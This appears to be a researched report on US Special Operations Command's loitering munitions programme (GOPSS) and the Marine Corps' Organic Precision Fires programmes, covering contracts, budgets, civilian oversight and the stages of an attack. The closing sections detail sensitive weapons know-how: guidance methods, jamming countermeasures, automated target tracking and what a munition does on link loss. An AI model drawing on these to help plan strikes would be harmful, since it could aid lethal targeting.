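# SOCOM's loitering munitions and the Organic Precision Fires programme

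## What Organic Precision Fires is, and what SOCOM's own programme is called

A loitering munition is an expendable armed drone that can circle over an area while its operator finds or confirms a target, then strikes by flying into it. US Special Operations Command (SOCOM), which trains and equips American special operations forces, buys these weapons so that small teams can hit targets beyond their line of sight without calling for aircraft or artillery. SOCOM's own programme for ground teams is called Ground Organic Precision Strike Systems (GOPSS). People often describe SOCOM's purchases as "Organic Precision Fires", but that is the name of a family of Marine Corps programmes. In both names, "organic" is the military word for equipment that belongs to the unit using it.

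### Between a missile and a drone

Williams (2025), in *Loitering Munitions in Modern Combat*, places the loitering munition between the guided missile and the drone. A missile crew normally needs a target before firing, whereas the operator of a loitering munition can launch first, watch the camera feed, and then choose a target. A large reusable drone such as the Reaper can also wait and watch, but it releases a separate weapon and flies home, and it needs a runway and a ground crew. A loitering munition has its warhead built in, which lets makers shrink it enough for one soldier to carry but means that each strike destroys the aircraft.

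Some newer loitering munitions can return if the operator finds nothing worth hitting. One is the Rogue 1, a quadcopter from the American firm Teledyne FLIR. It weighs about 10 pounds, flies for up to 30 minutes and has a range of 10 km, according to Breaking Defense (2024).

Williams is the pseudonym of a US Army Special Forces officer, and the article appeared in the professional journal of the Army's special operations forces. Special Forces detachments already train with machine guns, mortars and anti-armour weapons, and know how to call in air strikes and artillery. Williams argues that they lack a precise weapon of their own that also shows them what is over the next hill. Williams compares giving them one to the arrival of shoulder-fired anti-tank missiles, which let infantry face tanks without waiting for help. The team can also stay under cover while it guides the munition in.

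SOCOM's buyers had a further reason to want a weapon that teams can carry themselves, which is more useful when they cannot count on friendly aircraft overhead. Lt Col Tosh Lancaster, then in charge of the command's lethality programmes, said in 2024 that many of the things special operators relied on during the war on terror would not survive in contested environments.

In most of the article, however, Williams complains that Special Forces underuse these weapons and that teams rarely train with them. A small unit cannot request loitering munitions in its yearly allocation of training ammunition because higher headquarters keep them back. A team may fire one at an annual exercise or on a static range, which Williams considers a poor imitation of combat. Civil air corridors restrict drone flying on many Army ranges. Live practice is also expensive because each shot destroys the round. Williams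 cites a fiscal 2026 budget figure of $170,000 for each Switchblade 600, a larger munition made by AeroVironment (now AV).

Williams gives no count of the rounds that Special Forces teams hold or fire, so the complaint rests largely on one officer's inside view. It does fit what Lancaster told the 2024 SOF Week conference, the special operations trade fair in Tampa. He said his office had learned from three years of experiments that flying small drones was much harder than expected and that some systems needed a specialist. Williams also acknowledges that small models such as the Switchblade 300 carry light warheads and usually reach less than 10 km, that jamming can defeat them, and that crews in Ukraine have reduced their effect with decoys and cages welded over vehicles.

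### The Marine Corps programmes

Organic Precision Fires (OPF) covers loitering munitions for Marine Corps units from the rifle squad to the battalion. It has had three main branches, two of which share an abbreviation.

OPF-Mounted came first. In January 2019 the Marine Corps asked industry for a weapon that could reach beyond 7 km, farther than anything an infantry battalion then had, and as far as 100 km. Hughes (2021) reported that the Israeli firm UVision signed the resulting contract in mid-June 2021 to supply its Hero-120 through Mistral, its American partner. The intended users were the light armoured reconnaissance battalions, according to Shephard Media's *USMC prepares for precision fires down-select*. Overt Defense's *U.S. Marine Corps to Introduce Three New Loitering Munitions into Infantry Battalions* (2025) names a light tactical truck (the JLTV) and a version of the Light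 Armored Vehicle as planned launch platforms.

It is unclear what happened to OPF-Mounted after that. In 2023 the Marine Corps called for faster work on both the vehicle-mounted and the man-carried weapons, but a spokesperson told Inside Defense that the plan that followed put OPF-Light first in the near term. *PM Ground Weapons Systems*, the PAE Marine Corps page for the office now responsible for OPF, lists only Light and Medium. The service does not seem to have announced a cancellation, but OPF-Mounted most likely lapsed as a separate programme. Its role may pass to a new vehicle. An April briefing from PAE Marine Corps (2026) includes an "Operational Precision Fires" variant, also shortened to OPF, among six versions of the vehicle that will replace the Light Armored Vehicle in the same reconnaissance battalions.

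OPF-Light (OPF-L) is the version for rifle squads and platoons on foot. On 11 April 2024 the Marine Corps signed agreements with AeroVironment, Anduril and Teledyne FLIR under a programme worth up to $249 million over as many as eight years, Breaking Defense (2024) reported. The solicitation was for a finished product, light enough for Marines to carry, with a control station and a training simulator. AeroVironment offered the Switchblade 300 Block 20, a tube-launched, fixed-wing munition. Teledyne FLIR offered the Rogue 1 quadcopter, and Anduril offered the quadcopter it sells as the Bolt-M. The Marine Corps did not plan a contest to pick a single winner, because it regarded the two kinds of aircraft as complementary and was willing to field all three. It described recovering an unused munition as "beneficial" but "not critical".

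Orders since then have favoured the quadcopters. AeroVironment's first award was $8.9 million. Teledyne FLIR began with $12 million for 127 systems and won a further $42.5 million for 600 more in December 2025, according to Heckmann (2026), in *Marines to Make Weapon Integration a Priority*. Anduril supplied more than 250 Bolt-Ms during 13 months of testing and received $23.9 million in January 2026 for another 600, with deliveries running to April 2027, according to Shephard Media's *Anduril awarded latest OPF-L contract* (2026). Dividing the later awards by the number of weapons gives about $71,000 for a Rogue 1 and $40,000 for a Bolt-M. These figures are rough because Anduril's total also pays for control stations and other equipment, but both are far below the $170,000 that Williams quotes for the larger Switchblade 600. AeroVironment declined to tell Breaking Defense whether it had received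 a second order, according to *Marines to field light loitering munition to operational units in 'June timeframe'* (2026).

*On the Frontlines of Precision* (Vander Velde, 2025) reported in December 2025 that two infantry battalions would get the weapon early in 2026 for training and operational tests. By 22 April 2026 the Marine Corps had finished the operational testing and an "early capability release" to those first users, according to *Marine Corps Completes the Early Capability Release of OPF-Light* (Vander Velde, 2026). The announcement presents the tests as proof that the system is effective, but the programme office is judging its own product, and the tests it describes ended in simulated engagements. Col Bradley Sams, who manages ground weapons for the Marine Corps, said the units had so far received only inert rounds.

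It is uncertain whether ordinary battalions now have live rounds. Sams expected a fielding decision, and the first live warheads for units, in about June 2026. Jones (2026), in *U.S. Marine Corps launches kamikaze drone program for frontline units*, cites a Marine Corps contracting notice of 8 April that gave September instead. The two dates may refer to different steps, the decision and the deliveries. A budget summary on the contract-tracking site HigherGov shows money for live and inert rounds for four battalions, so the Marine Corps clearly intends to supply live rounds. But it does not appear to have announced that fielding began in either month.

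OPF-Medium, the newest branch, is unrelated to OPF-Mounted, though both are abbreviated "OPF-M". The Marine Corps asked companies for white papers on 23 April 2026. It wants an anti-armour weapon for battalion-sized formations that can be carried on a vehicle and then taken forward on foot. Sams told industry that two Marines should be able to move it. He also wanted interchangeable warheads and, possibly, the ability for one operator to control several munitions at once. PAE Marine Corps' *Portfolio Acquisition Executive Marine Corps seeks information on Organic Precision Fires* (2026) schedules a formal solicitation for 2026, a few prototype awards for fiscal 2027 and production contracts for fiscal 2028.

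### SOCOM's programme

SOCOM's name for its own programme developed in stages. In 2019 Cervantes, in *Accelerating SOF Innovation*, briefed industry on "Organic Precision Strike Systems", an umbrella for weapons launched from the air, the ground and the sea. Aviation Week's *SOCOM Shops For Next Wave Of Loitering Munitions* reported that the command later merged its purchases of ground-launched loitering munitions into one programme with authority to buy quickly. By 2022 SOCOM was using the label GOPSS on its slides. Lancaster, in *SOF Lethality*, gave its purpose as letting a unit strike fixed and moving targets, near and far, with its own weapons while minimising collateral damage. Munitions for special operations boats went to a separate programme, Maritime Precision Engagement.

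GOPSS weapons fall into three size classes, which SOCOM calls echelons. *USSOCOM eyes loitering systems for EW, other functions* (White, 2023), written for the defence publisher Janes, reports which weapons were in each echelon in May 2023.

| Echelon | Type of weapon | Munitions in May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Small drone with vertical take-off | None; SOCOM expected to look for one from 2024 |
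| 1 | Tube-launched | Switchblade 300 (AeroVironment), Hero-30SFR (UVision) |
| 2 | Crew-served or vehicle-mounted | Switchblade 600 (AeroVironment), Hero-120SF (UVision), Spike NLOS (Rafael) |

GOPSS has never been purely a loitering munition programme, because it includes Spike NLOS, a long-range guided missile. SOCOM was also further along with Echelon 0 than the entry suggests. Teledyne FLIR had held a training and evaluation contract for that class since 2022, a year before officials said they were looking for a weapon. The public did not see the Rogue 1 until May 2024.

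Echelon 0 has since split into Echelon 0A for aircraft and Echelon 0G for ground robots, each with nano, micro and mega sizes. The Rogue 1 is the micro aircraft; in May 2024 the nano and mega sizes were still unfilled. On the ground side, Lancaster wanted "bolt-on lethality", meaning a weapon that a team could fix to a reconnaissance drone one day and a four-legged robot the next, which would save money and training time.

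Some of the ideas for 0G have little to do with flying. White reported in *US special forces testing lethal Q-UGVs* that SOCOM was considering a 40 mm grenade launcher and a 12-gauge shotgun for robot dogs. Officials were then studying other people's trials, and one defence source told White that armed robots on wheels or tracks seemed to be "on a back burner".

### Why people mix up the two

SOCOM's industry briefings use "Organic Precision Strike Systems" and later GOPSS, and its contract notices use GOPSS or the name of a particular munition. No SOCOM programme officially named Organic Precision Fires appears in the public record. The names are easy to confuse because "Organic Precision Fires" and "Organic Precision Strike" differ by one word, and "fires" and "strike" overlap heavily in military usage.

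The weapons overlap as well. The Rogue 1 is in both OPF-Light and GOPSS Echelon 0. The Marine Corps chose the Block 20 version of the Switchblade 300 for OPF-Light, while Janes listed the Switchblade 300 under Echelon 1. UVision's Hero-120 won OPF-Mounted, and its Hero-120SF variant was in Echelon 2. A news report about an order for one of these munitions can therefore concern either customer. SOCOM also has its own Marine component, Marine Forces Special Operations Command, which leads the work on armed ground robots, according to one of White's sources.

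One SOCOM contract does contain the Marine name. In May 2024 the command awarded Mistral a contract for GOLAM II (Ground Organic Loitering Aerial Munition). The Pentagon's announcement, which HigherGov's *H9240324D0003* reproduces, lists "conversion from organic precision fires–mounted to medium range precision strike system" among the items. SOCOM's own award notice, copied in SAM Daily's *GOLAM II* (2024), shortens this to "OPF-M to MRPSS conversion". The Pentagon's wording shows that the M stands for "mounted". It does not refer to OPF-Medium, for which the Marine Corps did not request white papers until almost two years after the award.

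The main item in the contract belongs to GOPSS. A June 2025 order under the contract, listed in HigherGov's *H9240324D0003-H9240325FE013*, calls for a munition that meets the GOPSS Echelon II requirement. GOLAM II also has a history separate from the Marine programme. SOCOM's *Ground Organic Loitering Aerial Munition GOLAM II SOLE Source Notice* (2023) traces the development work to 2019 and to a different Pentagon office, the Irregular Warfare Technical Support Directorate. OPF-Mounted is mentioned only as what Mistral is to convert. The most natural reading is that Mistral was to turn hardware built for the Marine Corps, or at least its design, into a different system for SOCOM. Neither notice specifies whose equipment it was, how much there was, or what the conversion involved.

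## What SOCOM has bought, from whom and on what terms

SOCOM can sign contracts such as GOLAM II itself. Most combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations, depend on the Army, Navy and Air Force to buy their equipment. Only SOCOM and Cyber Command have buying authority by statute, according to *Special Operations Forces* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office.

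SOCOM's authority covers "special operations-peculiar" equipment, which special operations forces need but for which the services have no common requirement. The command can develop such a weapon from scratch or modify one that a service already uses. Loitering munitions fit that definition less clearly than they did a few years ago, because the Army and Marine Corps now buy several of the models SOCOM buys.

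### Budgets, ceilings and orders

GOPSS has no procurement line of its own and is funded from a SOCOM line for ordnance items under $5 million. The fiscal 2026 request for the whole line was $117.0 million. HigherGov's *Ordnance Items <$5M* says the line also pays for cannon rounds for AC-130 gunships, rifle and pistol ammunition, demolition charges, shoulder-fired rockets, air-launched missiles and some classified programmes. Defense Daily's *SOCOM to Buy Leidos AGM-190A for Small Cruise Missile Program* reports that SOCOM's 2026 request included $25.2 million for 84 small cruise missiles. These may account for a fifth of the line.

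The GOPSS share pays for small vertical take-off munitions, crew-served munitions, control kits, data terminals, spares and simulators. Some of these go to SOCOM's Marine and Navy components.

The line as a whole has shrunk a great deal since fiscal 2019, when it reached $417.3 million. The Department of War's official table, *Procurement Programs (P-1)* (2026), gives $132.5 million for fiscal 2025 and $114.0 million enacted for fiscal 2026. The fiscal 2027 request appears to be $237.2 million, about double the 2026 amount. Neither the table nor HigherGov's summary lists GOPSS separately or gives quantities and unit prices, so it is unclear whether loitering munitions explain the increase. SOCOM's procurement justification book would normally include that breakdown. The line also excludes research money, which paid for some of the early munitions.

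A contract's published value can also overstate what SOCOM has bought. The GOLAM II contract with Mistral is an indefinite-delivery contract, which sets the terms and lets SOCOM buy through delivery orders over several years. Its published value of $73.55 million is a ceiling on those orders, and the command guaranteed Mistral only $5,000 of business. In November 2025 HigherGov showed obligations (money the government has legally committed to pay) of $45.4 million, or 62% of the ceiling.

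### AeroVironment and the boat-launched munitions

On 31 March 2021 SOCOM gave AeroVironment a $26.1 million contract for the Switchblade 600 and funded $7.2 million of it at the start. According to AeroVironment (2021), the company was to deliver the munition and fit it to special operations boats by January 2023. SOCOM agreed to pay the company's costs plus a fixed fee, which suits development work because the final cost is hard to predict. The later orders to Mistral are at fixed prices.

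The announcement concerned an experiment, not a decision to arm the boats. SOCOM's spokesperson, Commander Hawkins, said in May 2021 that the munitions were "not intended for operational use", according to Naval News' *USSOCOM Tests New Switchblade 600 for all Platforms, Including Maritime*. Hawkins described research into whether such a weapon could launch from a static or moving platform and hit static or moving targets on the surface.

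It is unclear how this contract relates to Maritime Precision Engagement (MPE), SOCOM's programme for loitering munitions on boats. Scott and Hughes reported in *Switchblade 600 loitering missile to equip US Naval Special Warfare craft* that the Switchblade 600 would meet the MPE requirement. But the 2022 slides that Lancaster presented with SOCOM's maritime programme manager list Alion Sciences as the prime contractor for the MPE munition and Area-I as its subcontractor. The Switchblade 600 may have been a competing candidate or a separate experiment.

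The slides describe the MPE munition as a weapon with a human in the control loop, for use against people, vehicles and small seagoing craft. SOCOM approved the requirement in March 2018. It expected the first version to reach initial capability in fiscal 2024 and full capability in fiscal 2025, and it tentatively planned later versions as far out as 2050. It is not clear from the public record whether the first version met those dates.

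### UVision and Mistral

SOCOM's largest loitering munition award with a published value appears to be the GOLAM II contract for UVision's Hero-120SF. Mistral, a small business in Maryland, is the prime contractor and UVision's exclusive representative in the United States. SOCOM gave notice in May 2023 that it intended to buy from Mistral without a competition, on the legal ground that only one company could provide the product. It signed the contract a year later.

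A GOLAM II system includes the munitions, a launcher and a ground datalink with controls, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Mistral Awarded $74M Sole-Source USSOCOM Contract for GOLAM II Munitions* (2024). The contract also pays for spares, engineering changes and training. UVision planned to make the munitions at its own facilities in Virginia and at a new plant run by the contractor SAIC, with work lasting until 2029, according to the company release in EDR Magazine's *U.S. Government Secures $73 Million Contract with UVision and Mistral* (2024).

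SOCOM did not disclose how many munitions it wanted. *US Special Operations to get Hero-120SF loitering munitions* (2024), from the defence publisher Shephard, says the number is probably below 200 systems but does not explain the estimate. If that is right, the ceiling comes to more than $367,000 per system. This is a poor guide to the price of a single munition because the money also covers launch equipment, spares, training and the conversion of the Marine Corps design.

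Two of the orders are public. The June 2025 order for GOPSS Echelon 2 was worth $10.1 million, with work running to 26 December 2026, according to HigherGov. That amount comes out of the $73.55 million. A $920,120 order for munitions and spares followed in January 2026, according to HigherGov's *H9240324D0003-H9240326FE014* (2026). Neither entry gives the number of rounds.

SOCOM issued a new request for information about GOLAM II and the Hero-120 on 15 June 2026. It sought a light, crew-served munition that could dive at more than 60 degrees and launch from land vehicles, boats and aircraft, according to Govly's *USSOCOM Market Research for GOLAM II / HERO 120 Loitering Munition System* (2026). The front section holding the payload had to be removable for explosive safety. Responses were due within about two weeks.

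The request seems to have left little room for competitors, because any system had to work with Mistral's Hero-120 and the supplier needed authorisation to modify it. SOCOM may have been preparing a follow-on contract or checking again that no other supplier could do the work. It was probably not close to the existing contract's spending ceiling, since the published figures leave about $27 million unused if there were no other orders.

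### Teledyne FLIR and the Rogue 1 decision

SOCOM selected the Rogue 1, a Teledyne FLIR quadcopter, for the "micro" class of Echelon 0 aircraft after a competitive demonstration, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense in May 2024. The command next planned to buy limited quantities for further testing, which would help it decide whether to field the aircraft. Low-rate initial production, a small first run that supplies early users before full production, was to follow in late 2025.

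SOCOM does not appear to have announced whether it approved that production. Teledyne FLIR referred to "two years of customer fielding" and named GOPSS among the programmes involved, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Loitering munitions, launched effects had strong presence at SOF Week 2026* (2026). But in 2024 SOCOM was still describing its next purchase as test equipment, so the company may be counting evaluation sets as fielding. SOCOM gave Breaking Defense no further details.

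HigherGov's summary of the fiscal 2026 budget request includes GOPSS money for "VTOL micro munitions", and the Rogue 1 was the only aircraft in that class that SOCOM was testing in 2024. SOCOM therefore probably intended to buy the Rogue 1 with procurement funds, though a budget request does not prove that the production decision went ahead.

Teledyne FLIR has introduced a Block 2 version. The company says it has a range of more than 20 km, twice that of the original, and an anti-armour warhead. The company planned to begin deliveries by the third quarter of 2026 but did not identify SOCOM as the buyer.

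### Munitions without a visible contract

Janes listed Switchblade 300s and Rafael's Spike NLOS missiles under GOPSS in 2023, but SOCOM does not seem to have published a contract value for either. SOCOM may have bought both through a military service's contract, since it runs some of its purchases through the services' acquisition commands. The Janes list shows that SOCOM counted these weapons as part of the programme, but not how many it owned.

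### From SOCOM to the Army

SOCOM's purchases are small next to the Army orders that followed. On 26 February 2026 AeroVironment announced a $186 million Army order for the Switchblade 600 Block 2 and the Switchblade 300 Block 20, but did not give the value of each model's share. The Army placed the order under a five-year contract from August 2024 with a ceiling of $990 million. AeroVironment developed the Switchblade 600 Block 2 with SOCOM and toughened it for use at sea, according to the company's *AV Receives $186 Million U.S. Army Delivery Order for Next-Generation Switchblade Systems* (2026). The sea-going design fits with the boat experiments of 2021, though the company does not connect the two.

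The Army is a much larger customer for the Hero-120. Its contract with Mistral has a ceiling of $982 million and covers buying, fielding, training and support, according to ASDNews' *Mistral and Uvision Secure a $982M Multi-Year IDIQ Contract* (2025). That ceiling is more than 13 times GOLAM II's. HigherGov's *W91CRB25DA009* lists the contract as another sole-source award. HigherGov's *W91CRB25DA009-W91CRB26FA027* lists a September 2025 order worth up to $190.8 million, more than SOCOM can spend over the life of its own contract.

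How far SOCOM caused these sales is debatable. The link is direct for the Switchblade 600 Block 2, according to its maker. For the Hero-120, the evidence is mostly timing, and the Marine Corps had also chosen that munition in 2021, three years before SOCOM's main contract. The Army's contract is for the Hero-120, whereas SOCOM bought the special operations variant. SOCOM seems best described as one of two early customers that helped establish the Hero-120 in the United States.

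SOCOM was also testing the Rogue 1 before the Marine Corps selected it for OPF-Light, and by SOF Week 2026 the Army had it under contract for its Low Altitude Stalking and Strike Ordnance programme. SOCOM's trials gave Teledyne FLIR an early military user, but no public evidence shows that the trials decided the Marine Corps' or the Army's choice.

### The 2026 request for an air-launched munition

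SOCOM is also looking for a loitering munition that its aircraft can drop. On 26 June 2026 it asked companies for information about a weapon weighing no more than 95 pounds, with a range of at least 75 nautical miles (139 km), according to *SOCOM is seeking a long-range kamikaze drone* (Peck, 2026). An aircraft would release it at 5,000 to 30,000 feet. The munition would have to fly at 50 to 100 knots and, on arrival, circle for at least 40 minutes at 500 to 3,000 feet. Flying 75 nautical miles at 100 knots takes 45 minutes, so it would need to stay in the air for nearly an hour and a half.

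SOCOM tied this request to its Stand-Off Precision Guided Munition portfolio, which is separate from GOPSS and covers air-launched weapons, including modified Hellfire missiles and small cruise missiles. The two programmes are funded from the same ordnance budget line, so they are easy to confuse in budget reporting. Companies had until 27 July to reply. A request for information does not commit SOCOM to buying anything, and Peck does not report a purchase.

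### Civilian oversight

A military commander holds the authority to buy weapons at SOCOM, whereas civilian officials hold it in the Army, Navy and Air Force. Congress has made a civilian, the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Special Operations and Low-Intensity Conflict, responsible for overseeing SOCOM's equipment programmes, but the post carries no buying authority.

GAO concluded in June 2026 that the assistant secretary's office could not oversee SOCOM's purchases effectively, partly because its access was limited. In February 2025 SOCOM's acquisition executive refused the office's request to join a programme briefing. That November the office learned of a two-day meeting about problems with Armed Overwatch, a light attack and surveillance aircraft, only after it had taken place. SOCOM replied that in the first case it had shared the same information as before, and that the two-day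 meeting involved sensitive talks with contractors. The office also had only two Pentagon posts for monitoring acquisitions, and 13 people had held the assistant secretary's job since 2017.

GAO also examined nine programmes in detail. Five were late, by seven months to almost five years, and one had exceeded its cost goal. The Pentagon accepted all three of GAO's recommendations, including written rules on the civilian office's access to meetings and information.

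The nine programmes GAO reviewed did not include GOPSS. GAO chose SOCOM's most expensive unclassified programmes and others that the assistant secretary had marked for special attention, mostly aircraft and underwater craft. Its findings on delay and cost are therefore not evidence about GOPSS.

The staffing finding is more relevant because it concerns the whole portfolio. SOCOM had more than 80 unclassified programmes, and the civilian office actively followed 11 of them. Six were the specially marked programmes, Armed Overwatch and undersea projects. GAO does not name the other five, so GOPSS could be one of them, but it probably isn't. Inside SOCOM, the acquisition executive personally oversees less than 10% of programmes and delegates the rest, so a lower-ranking official probably makes the decisions about GOPSS. None of this is evidence of waste or misconduct in the loitering munition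 purchases.

The table lists the SOCOM awards described above. The 2025 and 2026 orders count towards the 2024 ceiling, so adding up the column would count that money twice.

| Date | Vendor | Munition | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2021 | Alion Sciences, with Area-I | MPE munition | Not stated | Loitering munition for special operations boats |
| March 2021 | AeroVironment | Switchblade 600 | $26.1 million; $7.2 million funded at first | Research and integration on boats |
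| 2022 | Teledyne FLIR | Rogue 1 | Not stated | Training and evaluation for GOPSS Echelon 0 |
| May 2024 | Mistral, for UVision | Hero-120SF | Up to $73.55 million | GOLAM II munitions, spares, training and conversion work |
| June 2025 | Mistral | GOLAM II (Hero-120SF) | $10.1 million, under the 2024 contract | Munitions for GOPSS Echelon 2 |
| January 2026 | Mistral | GOLAM II (Hero-120SF) | $0.92 million, under the 2024 contract | Munitions and spares |

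## How an engagement works and which steps are automated

Lancaster's 2022 slides on GOPSS divide an attack with a loitering munition into four steps: launch, fly, track and engage. According to the makers of the munitions SOCOM has bought, software flies the aircraft, follows the chosen target and steers the final dive. The operator plans the flight, watches the video, picks the target and can call off the attack up to the last few seconds. Some newer models add software that finds and labels possible targets, and their makers are less clear about what the operator still does.

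### Launch

The operator plans a route on a tablet and sets up the launcher. One person can ready a Switchblade 300 in under two minutes, according to AeroVironment's *Switchblade 300 Block 20* (2025). The Switchblade 600 weighs almost 30 kg in its tube and takes up to ten minutes to ready, according to AeroVironment's *Switchblade 600* (2025). Both work with the same type of tablet, which fits SOCOM's wish for a common controller. Compressed gas pushes the Hero-120 out of its launcher. A soldier can throw the Rogue 1 by hand or fire it from a tube.

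### Fly

An onboard autopilot flies the munition to the search area. *Multimode unmanned aerial vehicle* (Miralles, 2015), a patent assigned to AeroVironment, describes how this can work. The aircraft does all its navigation computing on board, comparing its GPS position and motion sensor readings with a stored route, then adjusting its control surfaces and propeller. The operator can send new waypoints by radio. The patent is useful because the company's datasheets reveal little, but it covers many possible designs and does not prove how any Switchblade in service is set up.

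The farther the munition flies to reach its search area, the less time the operator has to find a target. The Switchblade 300 has a stated range of 30 km and cruises at 101 km/h, so flying that far takes about 18 minutes. AeroVironment's product page, *Switchblade 300 Block 20*, gives a total endurance of "20+" minutes. An operator who used the full range might have only two or three minutes to search and decide, compared with about 14 minutes at 10 km.

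Navigation can fail when an enemy jams GPS, which drowns out the satellite signal, or spoofs it, which feeds the aircraft a false position. The makers have different answers:

- The Switchblade 600 Block 2 uses M-Code, an encrypted military GPS signal that is harder to jam or fake but still comes from satellites.
- The Rogue 1 can also navigate by matching what its ordinary and thermal cameras see, according to Breaking Defense. This should work without satellites, though probably less well over water or in fog.
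- The Hero-120 combines GPS with inertial sensors, which estimate position from the aircraft's own movements, according to Janes' *UVision unveils new HERO developments*. Inertial estimates drift with time. UVision's *HERO 120* (2025) promises "mission continuation" without GPS but does not specify for how long or how accurately.

The radio link carries video to the operator and commands back to the munition. All the makers encrypt it, which stops an enemy from watching the video or sending false commands but does not prevent jamming. The Switchblade 300 also hops between frequencies. The Hero-120SF uses Silvus Technologies radios that form a mesh network, in which each radio can relay traffic for the others, according to SOFX's *UVision Inc. and Mistral Inc. Choose Silvus StreamCaster SC4400 for Secure Communications* (2024). The Block 2 also uses Silvus radios.

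A relay or a handoff to a second control station extends the Block 2's range from 60 km to more than 100 km, according to AeroVironment's *Switchblade 600 Block 2* (2025). After a handoff, the person who chooses the target may not be the person who launched the munition.

Accounts conflict on how well the links hold up in war. DroneXL's *Why Are $400 Ukrainian Drones Beating $100,000 American Switchblades?* (2025) relays a report in The Economist that both the Switchblade 300 and the 600 struggled against Russian jamming and spoofing. Yuriy Borovyk, a Ukrainian drone developer, described Switchblades glitching and doing little damage. AeroVironment had already rejected similar criticism from The Wall Street Journal. Its *Switchblade's Success in Ukraine* (2024) reports thousands of the company's drones, including Switchblades, working in heavy electronic warfare. Borovyk develops drones and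 AeroVironment sells them, so neither is neutral, and AeroVironment gives no hit rate. The reports of trouble are at least specific about the cause, and jamming is a known weakness of any radio-controlled aircraft.

### Track

Once the munition is over the area, the operator searches the video for a target. Software can help with three different tasks that people often call "target recognition".

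Detection picks out a part of the image that may be an object of interest, such as a warm shape on a road. Classification gives that shape a label, for example "person" or "vehicle". Tracking follows the same shape from one video frame to the next so that the autopilot can steer towards it.

None of these tasks determines whether to attack. The label "truck" does not establish whose truck it is, who is inside or whether the team's orders permit a strike. Answering those questions usually takes information that is not in the picture.

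A munition can also track without detecting or classifying anything. With AeroVironment's "Tap-to-Target" guidance, the operator touches an object on the controller's screen and the munition guides itself to it. On the Switchblade 300 and the original 600, the operator therefore seems to detect and classify the target before the software starts tracking it.

The tracker can lose its target behind smoke or a building, or switch to a similar vehicle passing close by. To catch some of these cases, Miralles proposes software that compares successive images during the dive. If the picture changes abruptly, perhaps because a helicopter has flown between the aircraft and its target, the aircraft breaks off the attack without the operator. The patent also allows the dive to begin either on an operator's command or automatically, once the aircraft's targeting criteria are met.

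Picture quality also limits the operator. According to the patent, the small fixed camera on a light drone may show a building clearly but not let the operator tell one person from another. The patent's solution is to start a dive for a closer look and then call it off. The current Switchblade 300 has a camera that pans to the left, so the operator can keep the target in view while the munition circles, then attack straight from the orbit. The Switchblade 600 has a stabilised turret with four sensors.

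SOCOM's diagram includes "target verification" before the attack but does not show who does it. AeroVironment says Switchblade 300 users can confirm a target's identity on live video before engaging.

### Engage

The operator chooses an angle of attack (the Switchblade 300 offers three) and commits the munition, after which the software steers it. Miralles describes a mixture of two standard guidance methods. In pursuit guidance, the munition keeps its nose pointed at the target. In proportional navigation, it turns at a rate proportional to how fast its line of sight to the target is rotating, so it aims ahead of a moving vehicle.

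The operator can send a wave-off, a command to break off the attack, until shortly before impact. A 2020 USSOCOM briefing listed being able to "call off target" among its aims for loitering munitions. Guided bombs and most missiles cannot break off an attack this late, because as they close on the target they lose the height, time and energy they would need to turn away. A loitering munition has wings and a motor, so it can pull up and climb back to where it was circling.

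In one version of Miralles's design, the command must reach the aircraft at least two seconds before its closest approach to the target. A human operator adds another 0.5 to 1.5 seconds to that lead time.

What happens next depends on the model. A Switchblade can circle and attack again, but its datasheets list no way to recover it. A Hero munition automatically goes back to loitering or flies to a recovery area and comes down by parachute, according to Army Technology. The Rogue 1 can land, and a mechanical safety device makes it safe to handle, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Teledyne FLIR Upgrades Rogue 1 Block 2 with Extended Range, Larger Warhead*. Teledyne FLIR says Navy and Air Force safety boards have certified this. The company does not know how often troops recover a Rogue 1 but says they train for it.

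### If the link fails in the last kilometre

Suppose an operator sends a Switchblade 600 Block 2 at a parked vehicle from one kilometre away. At its stated sprint speed of 185 km/h, the munition arrives in about 19 seconds. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers about 29 metres in that time, so someone who was well clear of the vehicle when the dive began could be standing beside it at impact.

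With a working link, the operator may see the person coming and wave off the attack. If Miralles's figures held for the Block 2, the command would have to arrive while the munition was still about 100 metres away. With the slowest reaction in the patent, the operator would have to notice the person within the first 16 seconds. The limit may be earlier, because the Block 2 weighs 16 kg and most of the patent's worked examples are for aircraft of one or two kilograms.

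If the link fails as the dive begins, the operator loses both the picture and the ability to stop the attack. This is a likely moment for a failure even without jamming, because a munition close to the ground can drop behind trees or hills.

Miralles describes two ways to program the aircraft for this. It can break off and climb until it regains contact, or carry on and deliver its warhead with no further input. Breaking off protects the pedestrian but lets an enemy defeat the weapon by jamming it late. If the aircraft carries on, the weapon is harder for anyone to stop, including its owner. The check for abrupt image changes probably would not help, because one person walking into the frame alters only a small part of it.

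The makers do not disclose which behaviour they chose. AeroVironment's *Switchblade 600 Block 2*, a product web page, says that operators can control and engage "despite jamming, interference, or degraded communications". Neither that page, the company's datasheets nor UVision's brochure for the Hero-120 explains what the munition does when the link fails completely. It is therefore unclear whether an interrupted attack continues, or whether SOCOM's teams can change the setting before launch.

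### How the munitions compare

Every performance figure in the table is a manufacturer's claim, either published by the manufacturer or repeated in the trade press. The Hero column describes the standard Hero-120. SOCOM buys the Hero-120SF, which reportedly has better payload capacity and guidance, but there do not seem to be separate public figures for it.

| | Switchblade 300 Block 20 | Switchblade 600 | Switchblade 600 Block 2 | Hero-120 | Rogue 1 |
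|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight without launcher | 1.7 kg | 15 kg | 16.3 kg | 12 kg | About 4.5 kg |
| Endurance | 20+ min | 40+ min | 50+ min | Up to 60 min | Up to 30 min |
| Range | 30 km with extended-range antenna | 60+ km; 90+ km with handoff | 60+ km; 100+ km with handoff | Up to 60 km | 10 km |
| Recovery if unused | None listed | None listed | None listed | Yes | Yes |
| Wave-off | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
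| Target recognition | None listed | None listed | Detects and classifies | Optional | In development for Rogue 1 Block 2 |
| Source | AeroVironment; AeroVironment | AeroVironment | AeroVironment | UVision; Janes | Breaking Defense; Inside Unmanned Systems |

Sources differ on some of these figures. Janes gives the Hero-120 a range of 80 km rather than 60 km. UVision's brochure lists its weight as 24 kg, presumably with the launcher, while an older brochure, Rheinmetall's *HERO 120 portable anti tank loitering munition system*, lists 18 kg with the canister.

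The entry for the original Switchblade 600 also conflicts with an earlier report. Scott and Hughes listed automatic target recognition among the munition's features when SOCOM ordered it for its boats in 2021, but the 2025 datasheet does not mention the feature. AeroVironment may have planned it early and delivered it only with Block 2, or may have left it off the datasheet.
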